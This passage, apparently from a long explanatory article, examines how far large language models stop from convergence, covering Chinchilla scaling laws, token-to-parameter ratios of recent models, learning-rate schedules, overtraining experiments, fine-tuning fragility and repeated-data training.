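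Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, drew a bolder conclusion in April 2024, writing that the result could mean most language models in use were "significantly undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more", according to The Decoder. He also correctly pointed out that the Chinchilla law identifies the best use of a compute budget, not the point where a model stops improving.

But Karpathy's factor measures the amount of training, and under a power law, even a huge increase in training lowers the loss only slightly. With the constants above, 100 to 1,000 times as much text would lower the 8B model's loss by 0.026 to 0.029 nats, or less than 1.5%. The factor also depends on what counts as converged. Bringing the 8B model within 0.01 nats of its size limit would take about 23 times as much text, and bringing it within 0.001 nats would take about 12,500 times as much. Cutting the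 headroom to a tenth would take 540 times as much, which is within Karpathy's range.

It is also unclear what baseline Karpathy's factor starts from. He was writing about models in general, and Llama 3 8B had already received about 94 times the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. If the baseline is a compute-optimal model, Llama 3 8B was already close to the lower end of his range at release. His remark therefore can't serve as an estimate of how much more training that model could have used.

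### Tokens per parameter in recent models

Several newer models were trained on more text than Llama 3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, Pro and Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi, presents six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. For dense models, the total and active parameter counts are the same.

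| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 | 70 | 70 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3 405B | 15.6 | 405 | 405 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 37 | 671 | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 1,040 | 475 | 15 |
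| Kimi K2.5 | about 30.5, partly images | about 32.6 | about 1,040 | about 940 | about 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 | 13 | 284 | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 49 | 1,600 | 670 | 21 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 21.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 21.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 21.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 680 | 680 |
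| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 21.9 | 4.7 | 36.2 | 4,700 | 610 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 15.1 | 23.6 | 376 | 640 | 40 |

The parameter counts for K2-Horizon leave out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and back, and the token counts leave out a later training stage on about 1.9 trillion tokens of different text. The ratios of tokens to parameters vary so widely partly because developers tend to prepare one body of text and train models of several sizes on it.

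DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, or 21 per total parameter. Chinchilla's compute-optimal ratio is 20, so the model is heavily overtrained by the first count and almost exactly compute-optimal by the second. Both comparisons are partly valid. Training compute depends on active parameters, so Pro's run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of Llama 3 405B's. With the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model would have 284 billion parameters and train on 5.7 trillion tokens. Judged by active parameters, DeepSeek chose a far smaller network and far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

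The total number of parameters determines how much the network can store. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Each such layer in Kimi K2 has 384 experts and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. When Moonshot held the active parameters fixed and added experts, both training and validation loss fell. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model that used one in eight of its experts for each token needed 1.69 times as much compute as a model that used one in 48. The idle parameters therefore help, but the compute saving is modest for six times as many experts.

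*K2-Horizon* more directly compares a sparse model with a dense one trained on the same text. The sparse model, 36B-A4B, has 36 billion parameters and uses fewer than 5 billion for each token, while the dense model has 32 billion. Their loss curves stayed close together, with the dense model slightly ahead, and the sparse model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four benchmarks. Here the total parameter count is a much better guide to the model's behavior than the active count, although a new attention design that only the sparse model used may explain part of its performance. The result may not carry over to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which activates 3% of its parameters for each token, compared with about 13% for 36B-A4B. The Chinchilla ratio comes from dense models, so the optimal ratio for mixture-of-experts models needs to be measured separately.

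The choice of parameter count affects whether a model is called overtrained more than it affects the headroom. Under the additive Chinchilla law, 33 trillion tokens leave 0.024 nats of headroom with either count, and only the size term changes. The size term is 0.092 nats for a model of 49 billion parameters and 0.027 for one of 1.6 trillion, so the same headroom is 20% of the reducible loss in the first case and 46% in the second. "Overtrained" describes the balance between the size term and the headroom, so a model can be far from overtrained and still have very little to gain from more data. If size and data interact as Videau and colleagues found, a model that behaves like a larger one also has more headroom in nats.

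### Training Kimi K2 past its original end

Kimi K2 is a rare case of a very large model whose developer later roughly doubled its training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot first trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, then continued with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images mixed in a constant ratio. Moonshot also added a separate network for processing images, and later trained the model on long documents and videos.

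Moonshot probably would not have spent this much on a network it thought had nothing left to learn. However, the second half of the training added images, and a network that had reached its size limit on text could still learn to interpret them. The K2.5 run therefore shows that the original stopping point was not a limit on learning in general. Measuring K2's headroom would require training it on more of the original kind of text and comparing its loss on the same held-out text before and after. The Chinchilla refit suggests that doubling the text in this way would lower the loss by about 0.007 nats.

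### Which developers publish their curves

*Kimi K2* plots the unsmoothed training loss at every step of the main run. The K2-Horizon team released the training logs of all six models and 380 intermediate checkpoints. Meta's account of Llama 3's pretraining has no curve of loss against tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest closed models, have generally released neither loss curves nor token counts for their flagship models since 2023. Outsiders therefore can't even roughly estimate how far those models stopped from convergence, although worries about scheming apply most to them.

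### How the learning rate shapes a curve

Even a published loss curve is hard to interpret without the learning-rate schedule. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate starts falling soon after the run begins and follows half a cosine wave down, in this case to a hundredth of its peak. Moonshot and DeepSeek used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate stays constant for most of the run after a brief warm-up and then falls. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 10 trillion tokens at the peak rate and another 5.5 trillion as the rate fell to a tenth of the peak.

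A higher learning rate moves the model further with each batch, but it also amplifies the random error in each batch's gradient. The resulting jitter keeps the loss higher than it would otherwise be. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter, so the loss drops even if the model learns little that is new.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, put both effects into a formula:

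expected loss ≈ F(τ) + ¼ηV

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates so far, F(τ) is the loss that training without noise would have reached by then, η is the current learning rate, and V measures the random error in the gradient. The researchers derived the formula for a simple bowl-shaped loss, then tested it on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These had 10 to 80 million parameters and learned to predict machine-generated images piece by piece. The researchers replaced the factor ¼ with a fitted constant, and a single value of 0.21 was enough to predict the loss curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

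*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a steep valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. With a large learning rate, the model moves quickly downstream but bounces between the hillsides, well above the river, while with a small one it stays close to the river but hardly advances. This explains why the loss under a warmup-stable-decay schedule is higher than under a cosine schedule for most of the run and then falls sharply at the end, often to a lower value.

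Wen and colleagues support their valley conjecture with several observations. Along a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant phase, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between opposite hillsides. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, it declined steadily. They suggest that the valley comes from the text. Highly predictable tokens, such as those that complete a known fact, would produce the slow progress along the river, and tokens with many plausible alternatives would create the steep sides. A simplified model trained on pairs of words behaved this way. The mathematics assumes a single narrow river, which is a great simplification for a network with billions of parameters.

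In this picture, the loss flattens at the end of a cosine schedule because the learning rate is small, not because the model has converged. With a tenth of its schedule left, Llama 3 405B's learning rate was down to about 3% of its peak, so little noise was left to remove. The remaining steps contributed only about 0.4% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, so the model barely moved downstream either.

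Wen and colleagues tested this by continuing to train from decayed checkpoints. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, decayed the learning rate after 50 billion tokens, raised it straight back to the peak, and repeated the cycle to reach 100 and then 200 billion tokens. At each of the three points, the model did about as well as a separate model trained on a cosine schedule tuned for that length. The model could therefore still improve after its loss had settled at a low value. These models are small, but the mechanism depends only on noisy gradients and a shrinking step size, which large runs also have.

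### The K2-Horizon 375B run

K2-Horizon's largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, stayed at its peak learning rate to the end of both pretraining phases. Its developers then averaged the parameters of four late checkpoints. Averaging has an effect similar to decay, because checkpoints on opposite sides of a valley in the loss landscape average to a point nearer the bottom. The developers decayed the rate in a later stage, which they call mid-training. That stage also used more carefully selected text and a longer context, which let the model use more of the preceding text for each prediction.

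| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Context length (tokens) | Learning rate | Loss at start | Loss at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, phase 1 | 7.05 | 8,000 | Constant after warm-up | | 0.88 |
| Pretraining, phase 2 | 8.05 | 8,000 | Constant after warm-up | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Mid-training 1 | 1.09 | 32,000 | Back to peak, then down to 10% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Mid-training 2 | 0.50 | 128,000 | 10% of peak | 0.51 | 0.46 |
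| Mid-training 3 | 0.12 | 512,000 | 10% of peak | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mid-training 4 | 0.20 | 512,000 | 10% of peak | 0.45 | 0.41 |

K2-Horizon ended phase 2 with a higher loss than phase 1, despite training on 8 trillion more tokens. The loss rose because the phase 2 text, which had more web pages and less source code, was harder to predict, not because the model had become worse. The loss of 0.98 can't be compared with the 1.82 nats that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated as the irreducible loss of DeepMind's text, because K2-Horizon has a much larger vocabulary and about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text are synthetic, which probably makes them easier to predict.

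Within phase 2, the loss fell from 1.10 to 1.01 by step 50,000 and to 0.98 by step 240,000. The 1.10 figure is an average over the first 100 steps, when the team had just discarded the optimizer's record of past gradients and was raising the learning rate from almost zero. Much of the initial drop must reflect recovery from the restart and adjustment to the new text. The later fall of 0.03 nats, over 6.4 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, is better evidence that the model was still improving.

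Even that fall is hard to convert into headroom. The Chinchilla refit predicts a fall of about 0.007 nats if all the phase 1 training counted towards phase 2, and 0.031 nats if none of it did. The actual fall matches the second number, which might mean that the model was still adapting to the new mixture. But the refit's constants come from different text, and both measured losses are rounded to 0.01 nats, so the match may be a coincidence. The learning rate was also constant, so the 0.98 includes noise that a decay would have removed.

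Mid-training then took the loss from 0.98 to 0.41, but the table suggests that much of this drop did not come from the learning-rate decay. About 0.30 of the 0.57 nats disappeared between stages, when the developers changed the text or the context length but did no training. The largest of these drops, from 0.98 to 0.81, also includes the effect of averaging the checkpoints. A longer context lowers the loss too, because a token deep inside a long document is usually easier to predict than one near the start.

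Most of the fall in loss from 0.81 to 0.65 during the first stage of mid-training seems to come from progress on the new text, and learning rate decay probably explains less of it than it appears to. The 0.81 is an average over the first 100 steps, when the learning rate was still below 8% of its peak, and the 0.65 is from the last 100 steps, when it was down to about 10%, so the noise should have been low at both points. Some of the progress was made while the learning rate was high between those points. The loss also kept falling in the three later stages, where the learning rate stayed at about 10% of the peak.

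Meta saw a similar effect on benchmark scores when it included training examples from two mathematics benchmarks in the final learning-rate decay of Llama 3. The 8B model's scores on the benchmarks' validation problems rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405B model's scores hardly improved. Such late gains depend on what the developer adds to the training text, so they don't indicate how much more the model could have learned from the original mixture.

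### Loss curves with the same shape

Researchers can compare a large model's loss curve with those of smaller models because the curves often have the same shape. Qiu and colleagues trained each of their small transformers for its compute-optimal number of tokens. They subtracted the estimated irreducible loss from each curve and rescaled it so that the run length and final reducible loss both equaled 1. The curves for different model sizes then fell onto one curve, which researchers call collapse. With learning-rate decay, the differences between sizes were smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same model.

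Collapse follows from the additive law if the runs are compute-optimal. The size term and the headroom term are then in a fixed proportion at the end of every run. If r is the exponent for model size divided by the exponent for data, μ is the exponent for data, and x is the fraction of the run completed, the rescaled curve is

(r/x^μ + 1)/(r + 1)

Model size no longer appears in the formula. The value is 1 at x = 1 and approaches 1/(r + 1) as x goes to infinity, which is the size term's share of the final reducible loss. The observed collapse therefore supports the earlier result that compute-optimal models of every size stop at the same relative distance from their size limits. Under the Chinchilla refit, training such a model for ten times as long would remove about 28% of its reducible loss.

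In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same regularity in language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters at the AI hardware company Cerebras. They divided each loss curve by its final loss. The resulting curves matched when the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same type of learning-rate schedule, and the same balance between learning rate, weight decay and run length. With more tokens per parameter, the curves dropped earlier in the run and then stayed flat for longer. A long flat stretch is therefore normal in an overtrained model and doesn't show that the model has reached its limit. The curves of Llama 2, Meta's previous family, don't match one another because its models had different ratios of tokens to parameters.

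This regularity makes the end of a run predictable early on. Bergsma and colleagues stopped runs of a 3.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of the planned tokens, fitted the partial curves to a shape learned from much smaller models, and picked a weight-decay setting almost as good as the best one. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they needed 30% of the run. The developer sets the stopping point in advance, and that choice shapes the curve. No change in the model at that point marks it as finished.

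They also found that the training loss curves developers usually publish can, on their own, make a model look as if it is learning faster than it is. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss fell below the common curve late in the run, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with it. The extra improvement was therefore specific to the training text.

The K2-Horizon team reports collapse at a much larger scale. Its 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves almost coincide when each is divided by its final loss, even though the models range from 680 to 5,800 tokens per active parameter. Bergsma and colleagues found that this ratio changes the curve's shape, but they varied it by training a model of fixed size on more text, whereas the K2-Horizon models differ in size and saw the same amount.

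The additive law predicts near agreement in that case, because all four models have the same headroom term at every point in training and their size terms are only a small part of the total loss. With the Chinchilla refit, the 3.7B model would be at 1.018 times its final loss a tenth of the way through the run, and the 32B model at 1.019 times. Yet at the end of the run, the headroom would be 11% of the 3.7B model's reducible loss and 20% of the 32B model's. Curves this close together can't show which model is nearer to its size limit.

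## Small models trained far past the compute-optimal point

Researchers can use small models to look for the point where loss stops falling, without paying for a huge run. On a modest budget, they can train a network with 15 million parameters on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter. In such experiments, the loss has kept falling at every ratio tried, though more slowly than fits to shorter runs predict. Other experiments found that longer training can make a model harder to adapt afterwards, even as it gets better at predicting text.

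### A 15-million-parameter model after half a trillion tokens

Clark and colleagues normally trained their models for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. To see whether their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, had finished learning, they trained it again for a million steps, or 524 billion tokens, and lengthened the learning-rate decay to match. That is about 35,000 tokens per parameter, 1,750 times Chinchilla's ratio. The fourfold increase in text still lowered the validation loss by 0.05 nats.

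They concluded that "convergence is not a proper criteria" for text collections this large, and that researchers should compare models at a fixed number of tokens instead. They also failed to fit Kaplan's formula for loss and training steps to their learning curves, so they rejected the 10% rule as a shortcut for calculating a model's converged loss.

The result is a rough check on the Chinchilla law, since both projects used DeepMind's text. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the law predicts that the extra tokens would bring a gain of 0.07 nats, somewhat more than the model achieved. It also predicts about 0.11 nats of headroom after 524 billion tokens. That is more than three times the figure for Llama 3 8B, even though the small model had 19 times as many tokens per parameter, because headroom in this law depends only on the number of tokens, and half a trillion is few by current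 standards.

A high ratio means that the model's size accounts for nearly all of the reducible loss, about 1.5 nats here, but it doesn't by itself mean that little headroom is left in nats. The smaller measured gain also fits Videau and colleagues' finding that extra text helps small models less than the additive law predicts.

### Why developers overtrain

Companies overtrain small models to save on running costs, not to reach convergence. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how much they can save. A model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token to train and about 2N to run, a stage called inference. If the developer trains on D tokens and users later process U tokens, the total is

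6ND + 2NU

The Chinchilla rule leaves out inference compute. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed a target loss and looked for the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that reach it with the least total compute for training and inference.

A compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 577 billion tokens, takes about 4.5 × 10²² operations to train and another 5.2 × 10²² to serve 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer reaches the same loss and reduces the total by 17%. The savings in money can be much larger, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training uses 50% of a chip's peak speed and generation 1%. Under those assumptions, the compute-optimal design for a model of Chinchilla's quality serving 2 trillion tokens costs 36% more than the cheapest design, though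 it needs only 1.3% more operations than the design with the fewest. These figures rely on DeepMind's original constants, so the exact savings are uncertain.

### Training to 10,000 tokens per parameter

The calculation can recommend thousands of tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues tested whether models still improve at ratios that high. They trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on web text and code without repeating any data. Only the 150-million-parameter size reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. The 370-million-parameter size stopped at 1,000, larger sizes stopped at 500 or less, and the 6-billion-parameter size was trained only at 20.

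No loss curve levelled off, and average benchmark scores rose as the loss fell. The longest run used six times the batch size of the same model's other runs, so its final loss isn't strictly comparable with theirs, but the trend was already clear at lower ratios.

The long runs also changed the fitted scaling law. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they got β = 0.13 and an irreducible loss of 0.17 nats. With all the runs, they got 0.24 and 1.45. The two fits give very different forecasts for the 150-million-parameter model:

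| Runs used in the fit | Gain from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter (nats) | Headroom left at 10,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| All runs | 0.12 | 0.17 |

These values are rough because the published constants are rounded. Still, adding the long runs to the fit halves the predicted gain and reduces the estimated headroom by three quarters. Neither fit describes the small model's longest runs well, which Sardana and colleagues took as a sign that the formula isn't flexible enough to cover both very small and larger models. Headroom estimates based only on ordinary runs are therefore likely to be too high for a heavily overtrained model.

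Sardana and colleagues also used their curves to question De Vries's conjecture that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match the compute-optimal model's loss, however much text it is trained on. They found no evidence for such a critical size, since none of the loss curves had levelled off. But a small model's loss can keep falling without ever reaching the compute-optimal model's loss, if the model's size keeps the loss above that level. With the refitted constants, the Chinchilla law implies a critical size of about 15% of the compute-optimal parameter count. Below that, the size term alone exceeds the compute-optimal model's entire reducible loss. The experiments show that small models keep improving, but they don't establish how close their loss can get to the compute-optimal model's.

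### Does one power law cover the overtrained range?

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, studied the same range more systematically. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. At each ratio from 20 upwards, the reducible loss fell as a power of training compute, with nearly the same exponent. For the same compute, more overtrained models had higher loss.

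The Chinchilla law predicts this pattern. Suppose its two exponents are equal, and write M for tokens per parameter and C = 6ND for compute. Then N is √(C/6M) and D is √(CM/6). Substituting these into the law gives

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) / C^η

where η is half the original exponent, and a and b are constants. The ratio M affects only the bracket, which sets the height of the line, while η sets its slope.

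Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five small models, only one of which they had overtrained. To test it, they predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took 300 times as much compute as the five together. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. On a loss of 2.5 nats, a 0.7% error would be nearly 0.02 nats, about a fifth of the headroom that the Chinchilla refit gives for 900 billion tokens.

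This result is compatible with the overestimates that Sardana and colleagues found. The five models included one trained at 320 tokens per parameter, so the prediction for 640 extended the ratio only twofold. Sardana and colleagues also found nearly parallel lines between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter. Their overestimates came from fits that left out the long runs and from the most extreme ratios, which Gadre and colleagues did not test.

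Along each of the parallel lines, the model grows together with the text, so the lines don't show that a model of fixed size keeps improving at a constant rate. If a developer keeps the model fixed and adds text, M rises, the model moves from one line to the next, and its gains shrink as it approaches the limit set by its size.

### How repeated sampling favours overtraining

The case for small models is stronger when users ask for many answers to the same question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated sampling, in which a model makes k independent attempts and succeeds if at least one is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, the model succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 27 attempts, a model that is right 5% of the time has a 75% chance of giving at least one correct answer.

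With an inference budget of F operations per generated token, a model with N parameters can make k = F/(2N) attempts, so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts. Roberts and colleagues built this trade-off into the Chinchilla law in two ways, one by adding a term that shrinks as k grows and the other by predicting the success rate directly. They fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In both, the optimal model for a given training budget is much smaller, and trained on much more text, than under the Chinchilla rule.

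To check whether standard runs could predict overtrained ones, they then fitted the two versions to 85 existing checkpoints and compared the forecasts with 21 overtrained checkpoints of their own. The average errors were 2.8% and 8.4%, and both versions were somewhat too optimistic, like the fits of Sardana and colleagues.

In a direct comparison, every model had the same training budget and the same inference budget. On all eight tasks, the best overtrained model beat the model that was best without repeated sampling. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model succeeded 49.9% of the time and a 455-million-parameter model 27.3%. The budgets imply that the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts, while the larger one was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and had two attempts.

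The advantage remained after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. After fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model answered 66.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 57.6% for the model it was compared against. However, the recommended amount of overtraining across the three fine-tuning tasks was somewhat lower than for the original models.

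These gains depend on having a way to recognise the correct answer among the attempts, which is easier for a program with tests than for an essay. The models were also tiny, and some of their scores remained close to zero. But if users will sample a model many times, its developers have a reason to train it closer to the limit for its size than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

### When more pretraining makes a model harder to adapt

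Gadre and colleagues left open whether the benefits of overtraining last through later training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported cases where they don't in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more text. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks. This put it at the level of checkpoints from 1.5 trillion tokens. Under the same conditions, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

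Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text seen, so Springer and colleagues also trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch. Each run had its own complete learning-rate decay and used between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Past a certain point, the extra damage exceeded the gain from longer training, so models trained on more tokens had higher loss after the noise was added.

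Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint helped but didn't always prevent the decline. For the 30-million-parameter model, long pretraining eventually worsened predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. On two of the six, it worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself.

A simple network shows how the loss can improve while the model becomes more fragile. Springer and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the network now relies on weights that were previously near zero, and noise in the neighbouring layer passes through them. This adds 2dγ²σ to the loss after noise, where d is the network's width and γ the size of the noise. The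 net change is

(2dγ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.3. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and adds 0.3 through noise, so the network improves even with noise. Learning a feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01 and adds 0.03 through noise, so the network improves without noise but gets worse with it. The network learns weak features last, so the harm appears late in training.

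In a real network, the corresponding quantity is curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the point that training has reached. A long run can reach a lower pretraining loss at a point where the curvature is higher. Fine-tuning then moves the weights about as far as it would after a shorter run, but raises the pretraining loss by more.

Springer and colleagues' result seems to contradict the finding by Liu, Xie and colleagues that networks transferred better to other tasks when training continued after reaching the minimum loss. Springer and colleagues reply that large-scale pretraining on web text rarely reaches that minimum, so the two findings concern different stages of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues also attributed their improvement to movement into flatter regions of the loss landscape, which would make a network less fragile.

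### Is the extra text to blame?

Later work suggests that the training method causes much of the harm. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame the learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η. A high rate therefore keeps the model out of narrow valleys that it can enter once the rate falls. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that this rule holds exactly for language models, which use more complicated optimizers. In their experiments with four models of a billion parameters, fine-tuning at a lower learning rate preserved more of the original abilities at the same fine-tuning loss.

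Their account is compatible with the controlled runs, even though all of them fully decayed the learning rate. A longer run with the same schedule shape spends more steps at low learning rates, so it has more time to settle into a narrow valley. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds evidence from models trained on 2 trillion tokens. Full decay gave a slightly lower validation loss, but models with little or no decay often did as well or better after fine-tuning.

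Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of Springer's co-authors, tried to prevent this damage in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They used an optimizer that first nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the update from there. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with this optimizer and a standard one, then fine-tuned them on code. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1 with their method and by 0.5 with the standard optimizer, although the standard model's loss before fine-tuning was similar or lower.

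The new optimizer roughly doubles the computation per step, but it seems to help even when developers use it only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues took a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with their method. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model lost 31% less of its general abilities than it did with the usual recipe, and storing its weights at lower precision did less damage. Long pretraining thus doesn't have to make a model fragile, though it tends to under the usual recipe, which developers tune for the lowest pretraining loss.

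A much longer second stage of training raises a related problem. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran over 450 experiments on models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on D₁ tokens of web text, then either continued on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and continued on web text. Their fitted formula is

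L = E + A / (D₁^a × D₂^(b − c ln D₁))

where a, b and c are positive constants. More first-stage text gives the second stage a better start, but also lowers the exponent on D₂, so each further increase in text brings a smaller gain. Leaving out the c term made the fit worse in all eight settings they compared.

The formula implies that the curves for different values of D₁ all meet when ln D₂ = a/c. Beyond that point, the model with less pretraining would perform better. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in a small enlarged model at up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs hid any difference. They didn't see it in a larger model either. In their experiments, enlarging a half-billion-parameter model eventually gave worse results than training a billion-parameter model from scratch. Overtraining slowed later learning in these experiments, but they have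 not shown that a model of fixed size would end up better with less pretraining.

How much an overtrained model can still improve therefore depends on which text it is trained on next. The scaling laws assume more of the same data mixture, so they can't show how quickly the model would learn from a different one.

### From small dense models to frontier mixture-of-experts models

The small experiments cover token-to-parameter ratios as high as those of any large model whose token count is public. But because the models were tiny, even the longest runs used far less text than a current large run.

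| Run | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 15 million | 35,000 | 0.52 |
| Sardana and colleagues | 150 million | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 37 million | 3,100 | 0.12 |
| Gadre and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 640 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 2,460 | 32 |

These runs make it unlikely that a large model stops improving merely because it has passed a fixed ratio such as 100 or 1,000 tokens per parameter. They are much weaker evidence of how many nats remain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on more than 20 times as much text as any of the small models in the table. If model size matters too, as Videau and colleagues found, the smallest models are the least representative of large ones.

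Most of these experiments also used dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert learns only from the tokens routed to it, while the shared parts of the network learn from every token, so a single ratio of tokens to parameters can't describe both. With even routing, each of Kimi K2's 384 experts would be trained on one token in 48, or about 320 billion of the model's 15.5 trillion.

In a rare direct comparison, Clark and colleagues gave their 15-million-parameter model 512 experts without changing how many parameters each token used. Training this version on four times as much text lowered its loss by 0.07 nats, compared with 0.05 for the dense model. The version with more total parameters therefore gained more from further training, as one would expect if total size matters. But the experiment routed tokens to experts by a fixed rule, and both gains are rounded to the nearest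 hundredth, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

The fine-tuning evidence is even harder to apply to frontier models. OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning declined at roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter model had seen only about 430 when its tests ended. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is close to OLMo-1B's ratio counting active parameters, but has only 113 tokens per total parameter. None of these studies used a mixture-of-experts model, so they can't show which count predicts fragility. Springer and colleagues also left reinforcement learning, now a major part of post-training for frontier models, to future work.

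## Experiments that repeat a limited dataset

The overtrained small models trained on new text throughout, and their loss was still falling when training ended. When models train repeatedly on a limited dataset, their held-out loss eventually reaches a minimum and then rises. Researchers can observe this minimum directly by training past it, whereas they have to extrapolate to find the limit set by a model's size. The minimum is a true stopping point only for that dataset and training method.

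### Four epochs, then diminishing returns

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. The study first appeared in 2023, when most large language models were trained on their text only once. In one set of runs, they held compute fixed and cut the number of unique tokens, so the models repeated the remaining text more times. Runs of up to four epochs ended with nearly the same loss as runs on entirely new text. Beyond that, the benefit of repetition fell quickly, and by about 40 epochs another pass gave no improvement.

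They summarised this with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

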